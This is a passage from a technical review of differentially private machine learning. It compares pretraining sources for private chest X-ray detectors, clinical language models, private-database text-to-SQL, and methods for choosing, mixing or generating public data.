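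where A compresses the input x to r numbers and B expands them again. The factor α/r sets the strength of the correction. With r = 16, a layer that turns 768 numbers into 3,072 needs 61,440 new weights, compared with 2.4 million in W₀. For the whole network, LoRA trains 2.2 million weights instead of 49.5 million.

LoRA beat full fine-tuning in 11 of 12 comparisons at ε ≤ 1 and ε ≤ 6. On average, it added 10.0 points to models pretrained on ImageNet, 2.6 to those pretrained on X-rays and almost nothing to those started from random weights. On VinDr-CXR at ε ≤ 1, the ImageNet model gained about 16 points and reached about 76, still almost 15 points below the X-ray model with full fine-tuning. With LoRA, the X-ray model reached 92.5 on VinDr-CXR and 81.0 on CheXpert, which roughly halved the performance it lost to private training.

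For the ImageNet models, the learning rate for LoRA was 50 times the rate for full fine-tuning, so part of the gain may come from the larger steps. Either way, an ImageNet model's score under private training depends heavily on the training setup.

### Two scores for the same dataset

On CheXpert at ε = 1, an ImageNet-pretrained network scored 86.3 in the experiments of Berrada and colleagues and 67.2 in those of the Aachen team. The methods differ in almost every respect:

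| | Score of 86.3 | Score of 67.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | NFNet-F0, 72 million weights | ConvNeXt-Small, 49.5 million weights |
| Pretraining photographs | 14 million in 22,000 classes | 1.3 million in 1,000 classes |
| Private training images | 223,000 | 115,458, frontal views only |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 128 |
| Training steps | 375 | 36,080 |
| Noise level σ | 1.64 | 1.12 |
| Predictions | combined from ten saved versions | best single version |
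| Labels scored | atelectasis, enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs, consolidation, edema | the first three of those, pneumonia, no finding |
| Test set | 668 images | 29,321 images |
| Score without privacy | 90.0 | 81.8 |

In the last row, the scores are 8 points apart even without private training, so privacy can account for only the other 11 points of the gap.

The test set and the choice of labels are the likely causes of the 8-point difference. Berrada and colleagues used the small official test set, which radiologists labeled. The Aachen team used a much larger one, labeled by software that reads reports and makes mistakes. When Berrada and colleagues tested on MIMIC-CXR, where the labels also came from reports, their non-private network scored 81.1, close to the Aachen team's 81.8 on CheXpert. MIMIC-CXR is a different dataset with 14 labels, so the match is weak evidence at most.

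The remaining 11 points must come from how the two networks coped with private training. Two candidates look weak:

- **Network size.** A ConvNeXt with 27.8 million weights scored 66.5, almost the same as the larger one.
- **The number of photographs.** DINOv3, with 1.7 billion images behind it, scored only 68.9 on CheXpert under the Aachen team's training method. Labeled pretraining on 22,000 classes could still behave differently.

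Batch size is a more plausible explanation. The noise in one step has a length of about √p · σC/B, which is 3.4C in the large-batch run and 62C in the small-batch run, while the signal is at most C. The small-batch run took 96 times as many steps, so its noise had more chance to cancel. If the gradient always pointed the same way, the large-batch run would have only about twice the overall signal-to-noise ratio, mostly because it had about twice as many images. Real gradients change direction as the weights move, so noisy steps may do more lasting harm than this calculation accounts for.

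There is also good experimental evidence that the training method matters. Berrada and colleagues rank much larger batches as the second most important element of their method, after a suitable network design. Mokhtari and colleagues also found that larger batches usually helped on CheXpert. The LoRA results show that changing only the fine-tuning method can change an ImageNet model's score by 10 points or more. However, nobody has measured how much batch size, network design, pretraining set and amount of private data each contribute to the 11 points.

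The 15-point lead of X-ray pretraining may partly reflect how the networks were trained. In the large-batch run, private training lowered the ImageNet network's score by only 3.6 points. If an X-ray network trained the same way lost nothing to privacy and kept the 1.7-point lead that the Aachen team measured on CheXpert without privacy, it would lead by about 5 points at ε = 1, half of the 10.8 that the team found there. Neither team ran that experiment. Few hospitals could use the large-batch method on 12,000 images, because a batch of 4,096 would be a third of the archive.

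### Which patients lose accuracy?

Clipping and noise make it harder to learn from small groups, so private training could harm minorities more than others. Berrada and colleagues tested this on MIMIC-CXR by subtracting the AUROC for each age, sex, race and insurance group from the AUROC for all patients, averaging over 20 training runs. At ε = 8, the gaps were not systematically larger in the private models than in the non-private ones. The largest gaps by race and sex were somewhat larger in the private models, and the largest gaps by age and insurance were somewhat smaller.

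Some researchers argue that the unfairness earlier reported in private models came mostly from the models' low accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a private network with 81% accuracy did noticeably worse on its weakest class than a non-private network with 93%. When they stopped non-private training early, at about 80% accuracy, the two networks did about equally badly on their weakest classes.

In *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, performance differed more by age than by sex. At ε ≤ 1, the gap between the best and worst age bands averaged 3.6 to 7.2 points, depending on the starting point, while the gap between men and women averaged 0.5 to 1.9 points. Models usually scored lowest on patients aged 70 and over. The table gives the AUROC for the lowest-scoring group, averaged over the datasets.

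| Starting point | Worst group, ε ≤ 1 | Lost to privacy | Age gap, ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 49.8 | 11.4 | 3.6 |
| ImageNet | 61.3 | 17.7 | 6.2 |
| DINOv3 | 66.3 | 15.6 | 6.2 |
| X-rays, pretrained privately | 69.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| X-rays, ordinary pretraining | 78.2 | 5.9 | 4.4 |

Random weights produced the smallest age gap only because the model was close to guessing for all patients. The worst-off group's score is therefore a more useful guide than the size of the gap alone. By that measure, a mismatched starting point harms the patients who are already worst served. The DINOv3 model lost 15.6 points for its worst group, compared with 12.5 overall.

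The privately pretrained X-ray network had the widest performance gap between age groups, and its worst-group score was 8.5 points lower than with ordinary X-ray pretraining. Some of these groups are very small. VinDr-CXR records an age for only 16% of its test images, and only 69 of those show patients aged 70 or over.

Few medical studies have examined patient groups under differential privacy. According to the Aachen team, *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a 2026 review of 74 studies, found that several that did reported wider gaps between groups.

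### Hospitals that supplied no training data

A detector often has to work at a clinic whose patients were not in its training data. The Aachen team tested this by training on four of the five datasets together and testing on the fifth. At ε ≤ 1, the average score was 76.5 for the X-ray starting point, 70.6 for the privately pretrained one, 67.3 for DINOv3, 62.9 for ImageNet and 51.0 for random weights. Without privacy, the four pretrained networks all scored between 78.5 and 80.3.

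The private models in this test trained for only a few passes over the data, because the larger combined datasets used up the budget quickly. With VinDr-CXR held out, they made a single pass. Such short training favors a network that can already read X-rays.

The one exception at ε ≤ 1 was UKA-CXR, which consists mainly of X-rays from intensive care. On this dataset, the ImageNet network scored 67.4, the X-ray network 66.2 and DINOv3 61.7. The X-ray network was pretrained on MIMIC-CXR, whose images come from patients who arrived at an emergency department. The team suggests that matching the type of scan may not be enough if the patients and the care setting differ. The labels may also have contributed, since doctors at the German hospital recorded their findings on a graded form instead of in free-text reports.

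### Tissue, skin, CT and MRI

Most careful work on private medical imaging uses chest X-rays. Other kinds of scan have smaller and less comparable studies. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning* lists their results with and without privacy:

| Images | Accuracy without privacy | Accuracy with DP |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides | 82% | 81% at ε = 2.9, 78% at ε = 10 |
| Magnified skin photographs | 69% | about 43% at ε = 3, 61% at ε = 10 |
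| Brain MRI | 88% | 78% at ε = 5.6 |
| Chest CT | 99.5% | 97.4% at ε = 8 |

The losses range from 1 to 26 points. On tissue slides, the model with the looser privacy budget did worse, which suggests that differences of a few points in such studies can come from the training setup as much as from ε. The skin result is the most worrying, because skin photographs are the medical images most similar to web photographs.

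Private training also degrades models that generate images. In one study of moving MRI scans of the heart, the Fréchet Inception Distance between generated and real scans rose from 15.4 without privacy to 26.8 at ε = 10 and 29.8 at ε = 1.

These figures measure the total performance lost to private training in each study. The studies did not vary the pretraining data, so the figures do not show how much of the loss came from a mismatch. On tissue images, Thaker and colleagues compared web pretraining with training from scratch, but not with pretraining on tissue. The tissue models UNI and CONCH would be natural candidates for that comparison.

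## What do health records, company data and other restricted data show?

A network pretrained on photographs did nearly as well on chest X-rays as one pretrained on X-rays, until the hospital added formal privacy protection. The pattern could differ for the restricted text and tables that hospitals and companies also hold. Doctors' notes use much the same language as the web, which should help a web-trained model. Tables of diagnosis codes and company databases have few public counterparts.

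### Doctors' notes

In 2022, *A large language model for electronic health records* introduced GatorTron, a language model with up to 8.9 billion weights. The largest clinical model before it had 110 million. GatorTron's training text included 82 billion words of de-identified clinical notes. The larger models were more accurate on tasks such as answering medical questions, but that result is about model size and does not compare hospital text with web text.

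In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) at NYU Langone Health in New York pretrained a model called NYUTron on 7.25 million notes from 387,144 patients. They then fine-tuned it to predict death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, length of stay, the burden of chronic illness, and whether the insurer would refuse a claim. On readmission, NYUTron reached an AUROC of 79.9, which was 2.4 to 3.2 points above similar models pretrained on web and biomedical text.

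Pretraining on hospital notes let NYUTron reach an AUROC of 75 with about 10,000 labeled notes, while the same network trained from scratch needed 100,000. With 1,000 labels, NYUTron also beat a model pretrained on notes from the University of Florida, though scores varied a lot between runs at that size. This advantage disappeared as the number of labels grew.

By 2023, when *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* appeared, general language models had become far larger. The NYU group returned to that question in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They trained a model called Lang1 on 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of hospital notes mixed with 627 billion tokens of web text. They then tested it on the same five tasks, using notes from 2024, written after the pretraining data ends.

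| Model | Weights | How the team used it | Mean AUROC | Range over the five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang1 | 1 billion | fine-tuned | 85.2 | 76.7–95.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama | 70 billion | fine-tuned with LoRA | 80.5 | 70.4–91.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | zero-shot | 72.5 | 60.4–94.2 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1 billion | fine-tuned | 72.4 | 64.4–78.8 |
| GPT-4o | undisclosed | zero-shot | 59.5 | 49.4–69.8 |

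Comparing Lang1 with Llama 3.2 gives the best measure of the mismatch, because both models have a billion weights and were fine-tuned on the same labels. Lang1 led by 12.8 points, although Llama had trained on almost 30 times as many tokens. Further training on published biomedical text did not make up for Llama's lack of hospital notes. The adapted version trailed Lang1 at every number of labels, by 17.9 points with 100 labeled notes. Journal figures were also a weak substitute for hospital scans.

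The zero-shot rows are harder to interpret. Without fine-tuning, Lang1 scored close to chance on these tasks at every stage of its pretraining, so pretraining on the hospital's own notes was not enough to predict which patients would return. A general model's low zero-shot score therefore partly reflects the lack of labeled examples, which no pretraining text supplies. The GPT-4o score also suffers because the team estimated its probabilities by counting its answers over ten attempts, which allows only eleven different scores per patient.

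### A contrary result from Boston

Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *ClinicRealm*, using notes from MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from a Boston hospital. The current version of their study compares fine-tuned clinical models with general models from 2025 used zero-shot.

| Model | Pretraining text | Use | Death in hospital | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
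| BERT | books and Wikipedia | fine-tuned | 81.0 | 68.0 |
| ClinicalBERT | hospital notes | fine-tuned | 85.0 | 71.9 |
| GatorTron, 345 million weights | hospital notes, PubMed and Wikipedia | fine-tuned | 91.5 | 76.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | mainly web text | zero-shot | 97.1 | 87.3 |
| o3-mini-high | undisclosed | zero-shot | 97.6 | 87.6 |

The BERT model trained on hospital notes scored about 4 points higher on each task than the general BERT model of the same size. The large general models scored so much higher that this difference hardly mattered. Even Gemma 3 with 4 billion weights beat the fine-tuned clinical models. The uncertainty on the clinical models' scores is 3 to 5 points, too little to explain a gap of more than 11 points on readmission.

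The New York and Boston studies had similar results for predicting death but different results for predicting readmission. In New York, DeepSeek R1 scored 94.2 zero-shot on death, only 1.7 points below the fine-tuned Lang1. Jiang, Chen and colleagues suggest that the warning signs of death resemble those in published medical literature and case reports, which web collections contain. On readmission, DeepSeek R1 scored at most 71.1 in New York.

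The test format may explain part of the disagreement. Zhu and colleagues encouraged the models to write out their reasoning before giving a probability. The New York test used multiple-choice questions and, where possible, took the probabilities directly from the answer options, which may put a reasoning model at a disadvantage. MIMIC is also among the most studied hospital datasets, and excerpts from it may have reached the web. Neither study tested the general models of late 2026.

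### Diagnosis codes and test results

Structured health records list a patient's diagnoses, prescriptions, procedures and laboratory results as dated codes and numbers. The code books are public but the patient histories are not, so if the mismatch matters anywhere outside imaging, it should matter for these records.

The largest model of this kind comes from Epic, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals. Its Cosmos database pools de-identified records of more than 300 million patients from 310 health systems, and only contributing systems can use it. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* (Waxler, Blazek and colleagues, 2025) describes models called Comet, which were trained from random weights on the records of 118 million of these patients.

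Comet represents a patient's history as a sequence of medical events, including the passage of time, and learns to predict the next event. To estimate a risk, it generates many possible futures from that history. If 9 of 60 simulated futures include a readmission, the estimated risk is 15%. The model doesn't need separate training for each question.

The team compared Comet on 78 tasks with models trained specifically for each one. On readmission within 30 days, the largest Comet model scored an AUROC of 77.0, and the best specialized model scored 71.7. It also did better on four of five tasks that involve a sudden worsening of a chronic disease, such as an asthma attack. It did worse on every diagnosis task for patients treated for high cholesterol, and the team could not identify why.

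For first-time diagnoses in the general population, Comet beat the specialized models on one of six diseases by AUROC, but on all six by AUPRC, which suits rare findings. The simulation method may partly explain this mixed result. With 60 simulated futures, the smallest nonzero risk Comet can report is 1 in 60, or 1.7%, and each of these diseases affected fewer than 1.5% of patients.

Accuracy rose with scale. The three Comet models have 62 million, 119 million and 1 billion weights, and the larger ones generally predicted better. From many smaller runs, the team fitted the best model size N and number of training tokens D for a given amount of computation C:

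N ∝ C^0.520 and D ∝ C^0.512.

With ten times the computation, the best model of medical events is about 3.3 times as large and is trained on about 3.3 times as many tokens. Model size and token count grow with computation at close to the same rates as for ordinary language, but models of medical events need far more training data, about 1,000 tokens per weight.

By that ratio, even Cosmos is small. The 151 billion tokens in Comet's dataset are enough to train a model of about 150 million weights without repeating data. The largest Comet model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, so it went through the same patients' records more than ten times. Its better scores therefore come from a larger model and longer training, and they don't show what another 100 million patients would add. A single hospital's data would fall much further short of the ideal amount.

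Waxler and colleagues did not test general language models, but *EHRStruct* (2025) did, giving them structured records from intensive care units without further training. Gemini 2.5 scored up to 97% on tasks that depend mainly on the data in the record. On tasks that depend on medical knowledge, neither Gemini 2.5 nor GPT-4.1 exceeded an AUROC of 63.3, and several scores were close to 50. Some models gave no valid answer. Similarly, with scans, general models could name the type of scan far more reliably than the disease.

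Other studies use EHRSHOT, a benchmark of 15 prediction tasks with the records of 6,739 Stanford patients (*LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*, 2026). On this benchmark, *EHR-R1* (2025) reports that a 72-billion-parameter language model specialized for health records beat the similarly sized general model Qwen2.5 in every category tested zero-shot. *Count-Based Approaches Remain Strong* (2025) cites earlier evidence that a single prompted language model does not reliably beat classical models built on counts from the patient's record.

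Zhu and colleagues found that general models often beat conventional models trained on only ten patients, five with the outcome and five without, but specialized models did better when labeled data was ample. The researchers had also looked up the unit and normal range of every measurement and put them in the prompt. Part of the mismatch is that structured records lack such explanations, which a hospital can supply without training a model.

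### Questions to a company database

Company data offers a different test. The web is full of examples of SQL, the language programmers use to query databases, but it doesn't include a company's own table names, codes and habits. Researchers measure how well models translate questions into SQL by running the resulting query and checking whether it returns the right answer.

*BEAVER* (Chen, Wenz and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark built from three private databases used to run a university's administration, a research laboratory's computers and a housing complex. To answer one question about rooms in the "Stata building", a model must look up the building's code, 32, in a separate table. It must also work out that the MEET_PLACE column in the course catalogue holds the same codes as a room column in another table, because the database does not record the connection.

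The best system was an agent called ReFoRCE, which explores the database before it answers. It got 11.4% of the questions right with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 10.8% with GPT-5.2. It had reached 62.9% on Spider 2.0, a public benchmark designed to resemble company work, though possibly with a different underlying model.

*Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (Akbaş, Nehrozoğlu and colleagues, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison by running the same model on every benchmark. The model is Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model with 32 billion weights, and the benchmarks are two public ones, Spider and BIRD, and part of BEAVER. Of the methods in the table, DAIL-SQL shows the model similar solved questions, and MAC-SQL divides the work among three agents.

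| Method | Spider | BIRD | BEAVER, with the right tables and columns supplied | BEAVER, unaided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIL-SQL | 78.7% | 50.7% | 10.5% | 5.0% |
| MAC-SQL | 74.0% | 53.5% | 12.7% | 3.7% |

Unfamiliar data is only one reason for the drop. BEAVER's databases have about 100 tables each, against 7 in BIRD, and its queries are more than eight times as long. To separate the causes, Chen, Wenz and colleagues wrote different kinds of queries based on patterns in the organizations' real query logs. Averaged over seven models, ReFoRCE answered 32.0% of simple questions that required local knowledge. It answered 7.2% of complex questions that didn't require local knowledge and 5.4% of complex questions that did.

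Complexity thus accounted for most of the drop in scores. The benchmark does not isolate the effect of local knowledge, because the team left out simple questions that do not require it. On complex questions, needing local knowledge lowered scores by 1.8 points, but scores there were already so low that they could not fall much further. When the team gave ReFoRCE the right tables, connections and codes and a plan for the query, its average score rose from 9.5% to 25.9%. Even with this information, which the model could not have learned from the web, most answers were still wrong.

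Scores on public benchmarks have risen quickly. In 2025, the framework tested in *Spider 2.0* solved 21.3% of the benchmark's tasks, and ReFoRCE later solved almost three times as many. On BIRD, Google's Gemini-SQL2 scored 80.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 72.8%, according to The Decoder's *Google Research's Gemini-SQL2 tops text-to-SQL benchmarks by a wide margin*. The newest models with BEAVER scores are GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, so today's models may do much better on it.

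Future BEAVER scores will also need careful interpretation because Chen, Wenz and colleagues have published 7,978 of the 9,128 queries in anonymized form, and models pretrained from now on may have seen them. The 1,150 queries held back will better test how models handle private data.

These results also don't show how well models handle private source code. The drop there could be much smaller than the drop on databases, but that is a guess, based on the fact that a company's programs may rely heavily on public languages and libraries and that a model can often read the definition of an unfamiliar function in the same files.

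### Which words are hard to predict?

A company's email or a doctor's letter can consist almost entirely of ordinary sentences and still contain a few words that a model could not learn to predict from public text. In *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Das, Kolling and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to mark the sensitive parts of two text collections, such as names, phone numbers and order numbers. They then measured how well four open language models predicted the marked and unmarked tokens.

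A language model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the correct next token. The loss is 0.7 if p is 50% and 4.6 if p is 1%. Sensitive tokens had a clearly higher loss than other tokens both before and after fine-tuning.

A document's average loss can hide a few tokens that the model predicts poorly. Suppose a letter has 190 tokens with a loss of 1 and ten with a loss of 6. The average is 1.25, which would make the text look only slightly less familiar than usual. But those ten tokens may be the ones that identify the patient, drug trial or account the letter is about.

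The average can also mislead developers about when to stop fine-tuning. For the four models, the best time to stop was after 4, 2, 2 and 2 passes through the data when judged by the loss on all test tokens, but after 5, 6, 5 and 6 when judged by the loss on ordinary tokens alone.

Some of this difficulty comes from random strings rather than distribution mismatch. A random digit has a one in ten chance of being guessed, so a ten-digit phone number has a total loss of about 23 nats for any model that has not memorized it. More hospital text in the pretraining data would not change that, and a model that could predict a patient's phone number would be a privacy risk. Local codes, such as "Building 32" or a ward's private abbreviation, mean the same thing in thousands of documents, and a model that learns them becomes more useful without exposing anyone. Das and colleagues did not separate random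 strings from local codes, and their texts were simulated customer-service conversations and biographies written by a language model. The size of the effect in real restricted documents remains unmeasured.

In principle, differential privacy should hide a phone number that appears once, while a model can still learn a code that many records share. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, found that in practice a fact has to appear several times before a privately trained model learns it. Under stricter privacy budgets, the model failed to learn facts even at the highest frequencies they tried.

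They also tested whether familiarity helps by fine-tuning GPT-J, a model whose pretraining data ends in 2020, on Wikipedia articles written later. Some articles covered science, where much of the background existed before 2020, and others covered AI products that did not exist in 2020. The model then wrote articles on these topics, and software checked what share of its claims the real articles supported.

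| Topic | Before fine-tuning on these topics | Fine-tuned, no privacy | ε = 16 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 52.1% | 56.1% | 53.6% | 53.5% |
| AI products | 32.9% | 37.7% | 33.8% | 31.6% |

Fine-tuning without differential privacy added 4 to 5 points on both science and AI products. At ε = 8, the model kept about a third of the gain on science and none of it on AI products. The result fits the idea that privacy reduces the gains from fine-tuning most where pretraining left a gap. But the differences are small, the fine-tuning set had only 231 science articles and 124 AI articles, and Wikipedia is public rather than restricted data.

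### Does language transfer better than images?

Many researchers expect web pretraining to transfer more easily to private text than to private images, and Bao and Bindschaedler's review also suggested this. The expectation is reasonable because a discharge letter shares its grammar, most of its vocabulary and much of its medical knowledge with online textbooks and journal articles, while a photograph of a dog shares little with an X-ray beyond edges and shapes.

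The strongest evidence for this view is that the best general models scored 94 or more in both New York and Boston when predicting death from hospital notes zero-shot. No general model scored close to that on the harder scan-reading tasks, such as finding blood clots in CT scans.

The fine-tuning results show that pretraining on a hospital's own text clearly still helps, even though that text shares a grammar with public text. In New York, pretraining on hospital notes added 12.8 points for models of equal size. In the chest X-ray experiments from Aachen, pretraining on X-rays instead of ImageNet photographs added 2.6 points without privacy protection. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, and predicting what will happen to a patient is harder than describing a picture.

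Model size seems to matter more for text than for images. The general model with 70 billion weights closed almost two-thirds of the gap between Llama 3.2 and Lang1, even though the team trained only small added matrices on the hospital's notes. Larger versions of the image model DINOv3 were not reliably better on medical scans. A very large language model may have been trained on enough medical writing from the web to make up for its lack of hospital files, but the web has no comparable supply of scans.

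The advantage also shrinks as records become less like prose. General models did well on notes, poorly on many predictions from coded histories, and very badly on large private databases, which combine difficult queries with unfamiliar names. A hospital or bank keeps all of these kinds of data, so knowing that its data is "text" does little to predict how well a web-trained model will handle it.

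It is mostly unknown how these comparisons would change under differential privacy. The NYU teams fine-tuned without it, and on X-rays it widened the 2.6-point gap to 15 points. Repeating the Aachen design on hospital notes, with Llama 3.2 and Lang1 among the starting points, would show whether the 12.8-point gap also widens.

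## What can be done when no public data resembles the private data?

Under strict privacy, the Aachen team's X-ray detectors performed best when pretrained on another hospital's X-rays, but those X-rays are patient records too. Bao and Bindschaedler note that the assumption that pretraining data is not sensitive becomes "increasingly dubious the more similar" that data is to the private data, even though similarity also improves the results.

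MIMIC-CXR, for example, contains X-rays of patients at a Boston hospital, which removed their names and released the images for research after a review board waived individual consent. If another hospital uses DP-SGD to fine-tune a model pretrained on these images, the privacy guarantee covers that hospital's patients but not the ones in Boston. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* calls the usual assumption that public pretraining data needs no privacy protection "hard to defend" when the data consists of patient records.

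Experiments often label datasets "public" or "private" for convenience. Chen and colleagues treated MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert as public, although both require a signed agreement. Their private dataset was ChestX-ray14, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) lets anyone download and use freely.

### Choosing the closest public dataset

A hospital with several imperfect public datasets to choose from needs a way to rank them. Gu, Kamath and Wu (2023), in *Choosing Public Datasets for Private Machine Learning via Gradient Subspace Distance*, use the fact that a network's gradients mostly stay within a few directions during training, out of the millions available. If public and private images push the weights in the same few directions, the public images should be useful. The method has four steps:

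1. Take a batch of private images and a batch of public ones, and give them all random labels.
2. Run both batches through the same network and record each image's gradient.
3. For each batch, find the k directions that capture most of its gradients.
4. Compute the angles θ₁, …, θ_k between the two sets of directions, and from them the distance

d = √(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θ_k).

The distance is 0 if the two sets of directions span the same space. For two directions at angles of 10° and 20°, it is √(0.03 + 0.12), or about 0.38.

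The team tested the distance on ChestX-ray14 with two ways of using public data. One, a variant of DP-SGD, splits each private gradient into the part along the public directions and the remainder, then clips each part and adds noise to it separately. The other takes a network with downloaded weights, trains a small part of it further on the public set, and then fine-tunes privately. The two experiments used different networks, so their distances are not comparable.

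| Public data | Distance, split gradients | AUROC, split gradients | Distance, extra pretraining | AUROC, extra pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out images from ChestX-ray14 | 0.15 | 69.0 | 0.44 | 73.0 |
| Another chest X-ray collection | 0.36 | 66.6 | 0.59 | 71.9 |
| None | | 64.9 | | 70.9 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.55 | 48.8 | 0.98 | 70.8 |

The ranking by distance matched the ranking by AUROC in both experiments. Badly matched public data ruined the split-gradient method, which did worse than guessing with CIFAR-100, but it did almost no harm as extra pretraining. The theory explains why the split-gradient method is so sensitive. With n private examples and p weights, and leaving out logarithms, its excess error is at most of the order of

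√k/(εn) + D√p/(εn),

where D grows with the distance. The first term is the cost of adding noise in only k directions. The mismatch adds the second, and √p is in the thousands for a network with millions of weights.

Measuring the distance takes little compute. It needs one batch of private images, and a probe network with about 30,000 weights ranked the X-ray candidates in the same order as much larger networks. The probe was less reliable at ranking poor candidates. For a private set of skin lesions, it ranked CIFAR-100 as closer than chest X-rays, but a vision transformer did slightly better after extra pretraining on the X-rays.

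The private batch has no formal protection in these experiments. Gu and colleagues argue that the leak is small and compare it to the leak from tuning training settings on private data, one that researchers usually ignore. They also describe a private version of the measure but did not test it. The number of private images needed for its accuracy guarantee grows in proportion to the number of weights, so a hospital with 12,000 X-rays would have difficulty meeting it even with the small probe.

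Because the labels are random, the distance depends only on the images, so it can detect covariate shift but not concept shift. If two hospitals labeled the same X-rays by different rules, the distance between their datasets would be zero. Chen and colleagues could not use the measure because their candidate sources shared the same images and differed only in the labels.

The best public data in the table came from the private collection itself. On skin lesions, Gu and colleagues treated 300 images from that collection as public, which raised the AUROC from 85.4 to 87.1. A hospital could imitate this by asking 300 current patients for consent, which is far easier than tracing everyone in an old archive. However, the patients who agree may differ from those who refuse.

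### Mixing several public datasets

DP-MixMin, which Chen and colleagues introduced in October 2026, learns how much of each public source to use. For example, a developer might train a small "proxy" model on each of two sources. For a patient who has the disease, the first proxy gives a probability of 0.9 and the second gives 0.2. Equal weights give a combined probability of 0.55 and a loss of −ln 0.55, or 0.60. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 give 0.76 and a loss of 0.27, so this patient is evidence for using more of the first source.

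In general, the method looks for weights λ₁, …, λ_k that add up to 1 and minimise the average over private examples of

L(λ₁f₁(x) + … + λ_k f_k(x), y),

where f_i is the proxy for source i and L is the loss. If every proxy were the best possible model for its source, and all the sources contained the same kinds of inputs, these weights would also be the best proportions for pretraining. The search is easy to make private because it involves only k numbers and a convex loss. For a fixed error, the ε it needs grows at worst with √k, while trying out random mixtures privately can require an ε that grows with k.

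The full procedure has four steps:

1. Train a proxy model on each public source.
2. Learn the mixture weights with DP on one part of the private data, usually 10%.
3. Pretrain a new model on the public sources in those proportions.
4. Fine-tune it with DP-SGD on the rest of the private data.

Steps 2 and 4 use disjoint sets of private records, so the overall ε is the larger of the two budgets, not their sum. The mixture therefore uses up some of the hospital's records instead of its privacy budget.

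In the X-ray experiments, the "sources" were the 14 findings labeled in a single collection, either CheXpert or MIMIC-CXR. The mixture therefore set the weight of each finding's label in pretraining, while the images stayed the same. The private tasks were the 14 findings in ChestX-ray14. The table gives the average AUROC for ResNet-18, a small network, starting from random weights.

| Pretraining | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 |
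|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6 | 65.6 | 67.5 |
| CheXpert, equal weights | 67.0 | 68.7 | 70.1 |
| CheXpert, learned weights | 70.7 | 71.9 | 72.9 |
| MIMIC-CXR, equal weights | 67.9 | 69.6 | 70.6 |
| MIMIC-CXR, learned weights | 71.2 | 72.4 | 73.0 |

Learned weights beat equal weights by 2.4 to 3.7 points, with larger gains under stricter privacy. The largest gain was on enlarged hearts, where the AUROC at ε = 1 rose from 71.0 to 87.2 with CheXpert. On pneumonia, learned weights did slightly worse than equal weights with CheXpert and slightly better with MIMIC-CXR. Both differences are within the variation between runs.

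Equal weighting is a weak baseline here because it trains the network to predict a single number that blends all 14 findings, whereas developers normally train a network to predict each finding separately. The experiments included neither that standard method nor a network pretrained on ImageNet, so they do not show how much DP-MixMin would improve on the models a hospital can already download.

The text experiment is closer to what "mixing datasets" suggests. The private data was about 80,000 emails from 148 employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and the privacy guarantee covered everything a person had sent. The public data came from 16 domains of the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text. The experiment measured perplexity, which is roughly how many equally likely next words the model's uncertainty amounts to, so lower is better. At ε = 1, learned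 weights reduced perplexity from 19.9 to 16.8 (16%), using 30% of the private data to find the weights. With 10%, perplexity averaged 18.0 and varied much more between runs.

DP-MixMin requires far more computing than downloading a pretrained model, because the developer has to obtain the raw public data and pretrain on it. The X-ray experiments took about 20,000 GPU-hours in total. The method also needs enough private data to find good weights. The team's rule of thumb is that the error in the weights is about 1/√T for T private examples when ε is 1 or more. If T is a tenth of the private images, it is 8,970 for ChestX-ray14's training set and 1,200 for the example hospital, so the hospital's error would be nearly three times as large.

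The weights can leak information if the developer learns them without noise. The team attacked the weights to estimate the actual privacy loss and found an ε of up to 5.6 without noise and at most 0.13 with it. The noise does not protect the patients in the "public" X-rays. Mixing sources also cannot supply anything that all of them lack.

### Writing stand-in records

For tabular data, developers may not have even a poorly matched public dataset. When Israel's health authorities prepared a private release of the national birth registry, the team found only one open birth dataset worldwide, from the United States. Hod, Rosenblatt and Stoyanovich (2025), in *Do You Really Need Public Data?*, asked whether a language model could generate a substitute from the table's schema alone, meaning its column names, their short descriptions and the permitted values.

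One study used a language model to generate substitute public data in two ways. In the first, the model wrote rows of data directly. In the second, it acted as a panel of experts that proposed constraints (a ten-year-old has fewer than ten years of schooling), decided which columns influence which others, and gave a formula for each column. A program then drew records from the formulas. A classifier was pretrained on the generated records and fine-tuned with DP-SGD on the real ones.

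On a Spanish disability survey with 1,469 records, pretraining on rows written by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the AUROC by 17 points at ε = 1, compared with 19 points for real public data from an earlier edition of the survey. Gains were similar on a workplace survey with 1,400 records. Records drawn at random from the permitted values gave almost no benefit, so the gain came from the language model's knowledge of how the columns relate.

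Neither the invented data nor the real public data helped on a census dataset with 23,006 records, but both helped when the team cut that dataset to a twentieth of its size. The team estimates that both are useful for datasets of roughly 10,000 records or fewer, so a hospital with 12,000 patient records would be just outside that range.

The invented data often differed greatly from the real data by standard statistical measures, and similarity did not clearly predict usefulness. A stand-in may therefore need only the right relationships between columns, not realistic records. This fits Ganesh and colleagues' finding that public data helps mainly by steering early training toward a good region.

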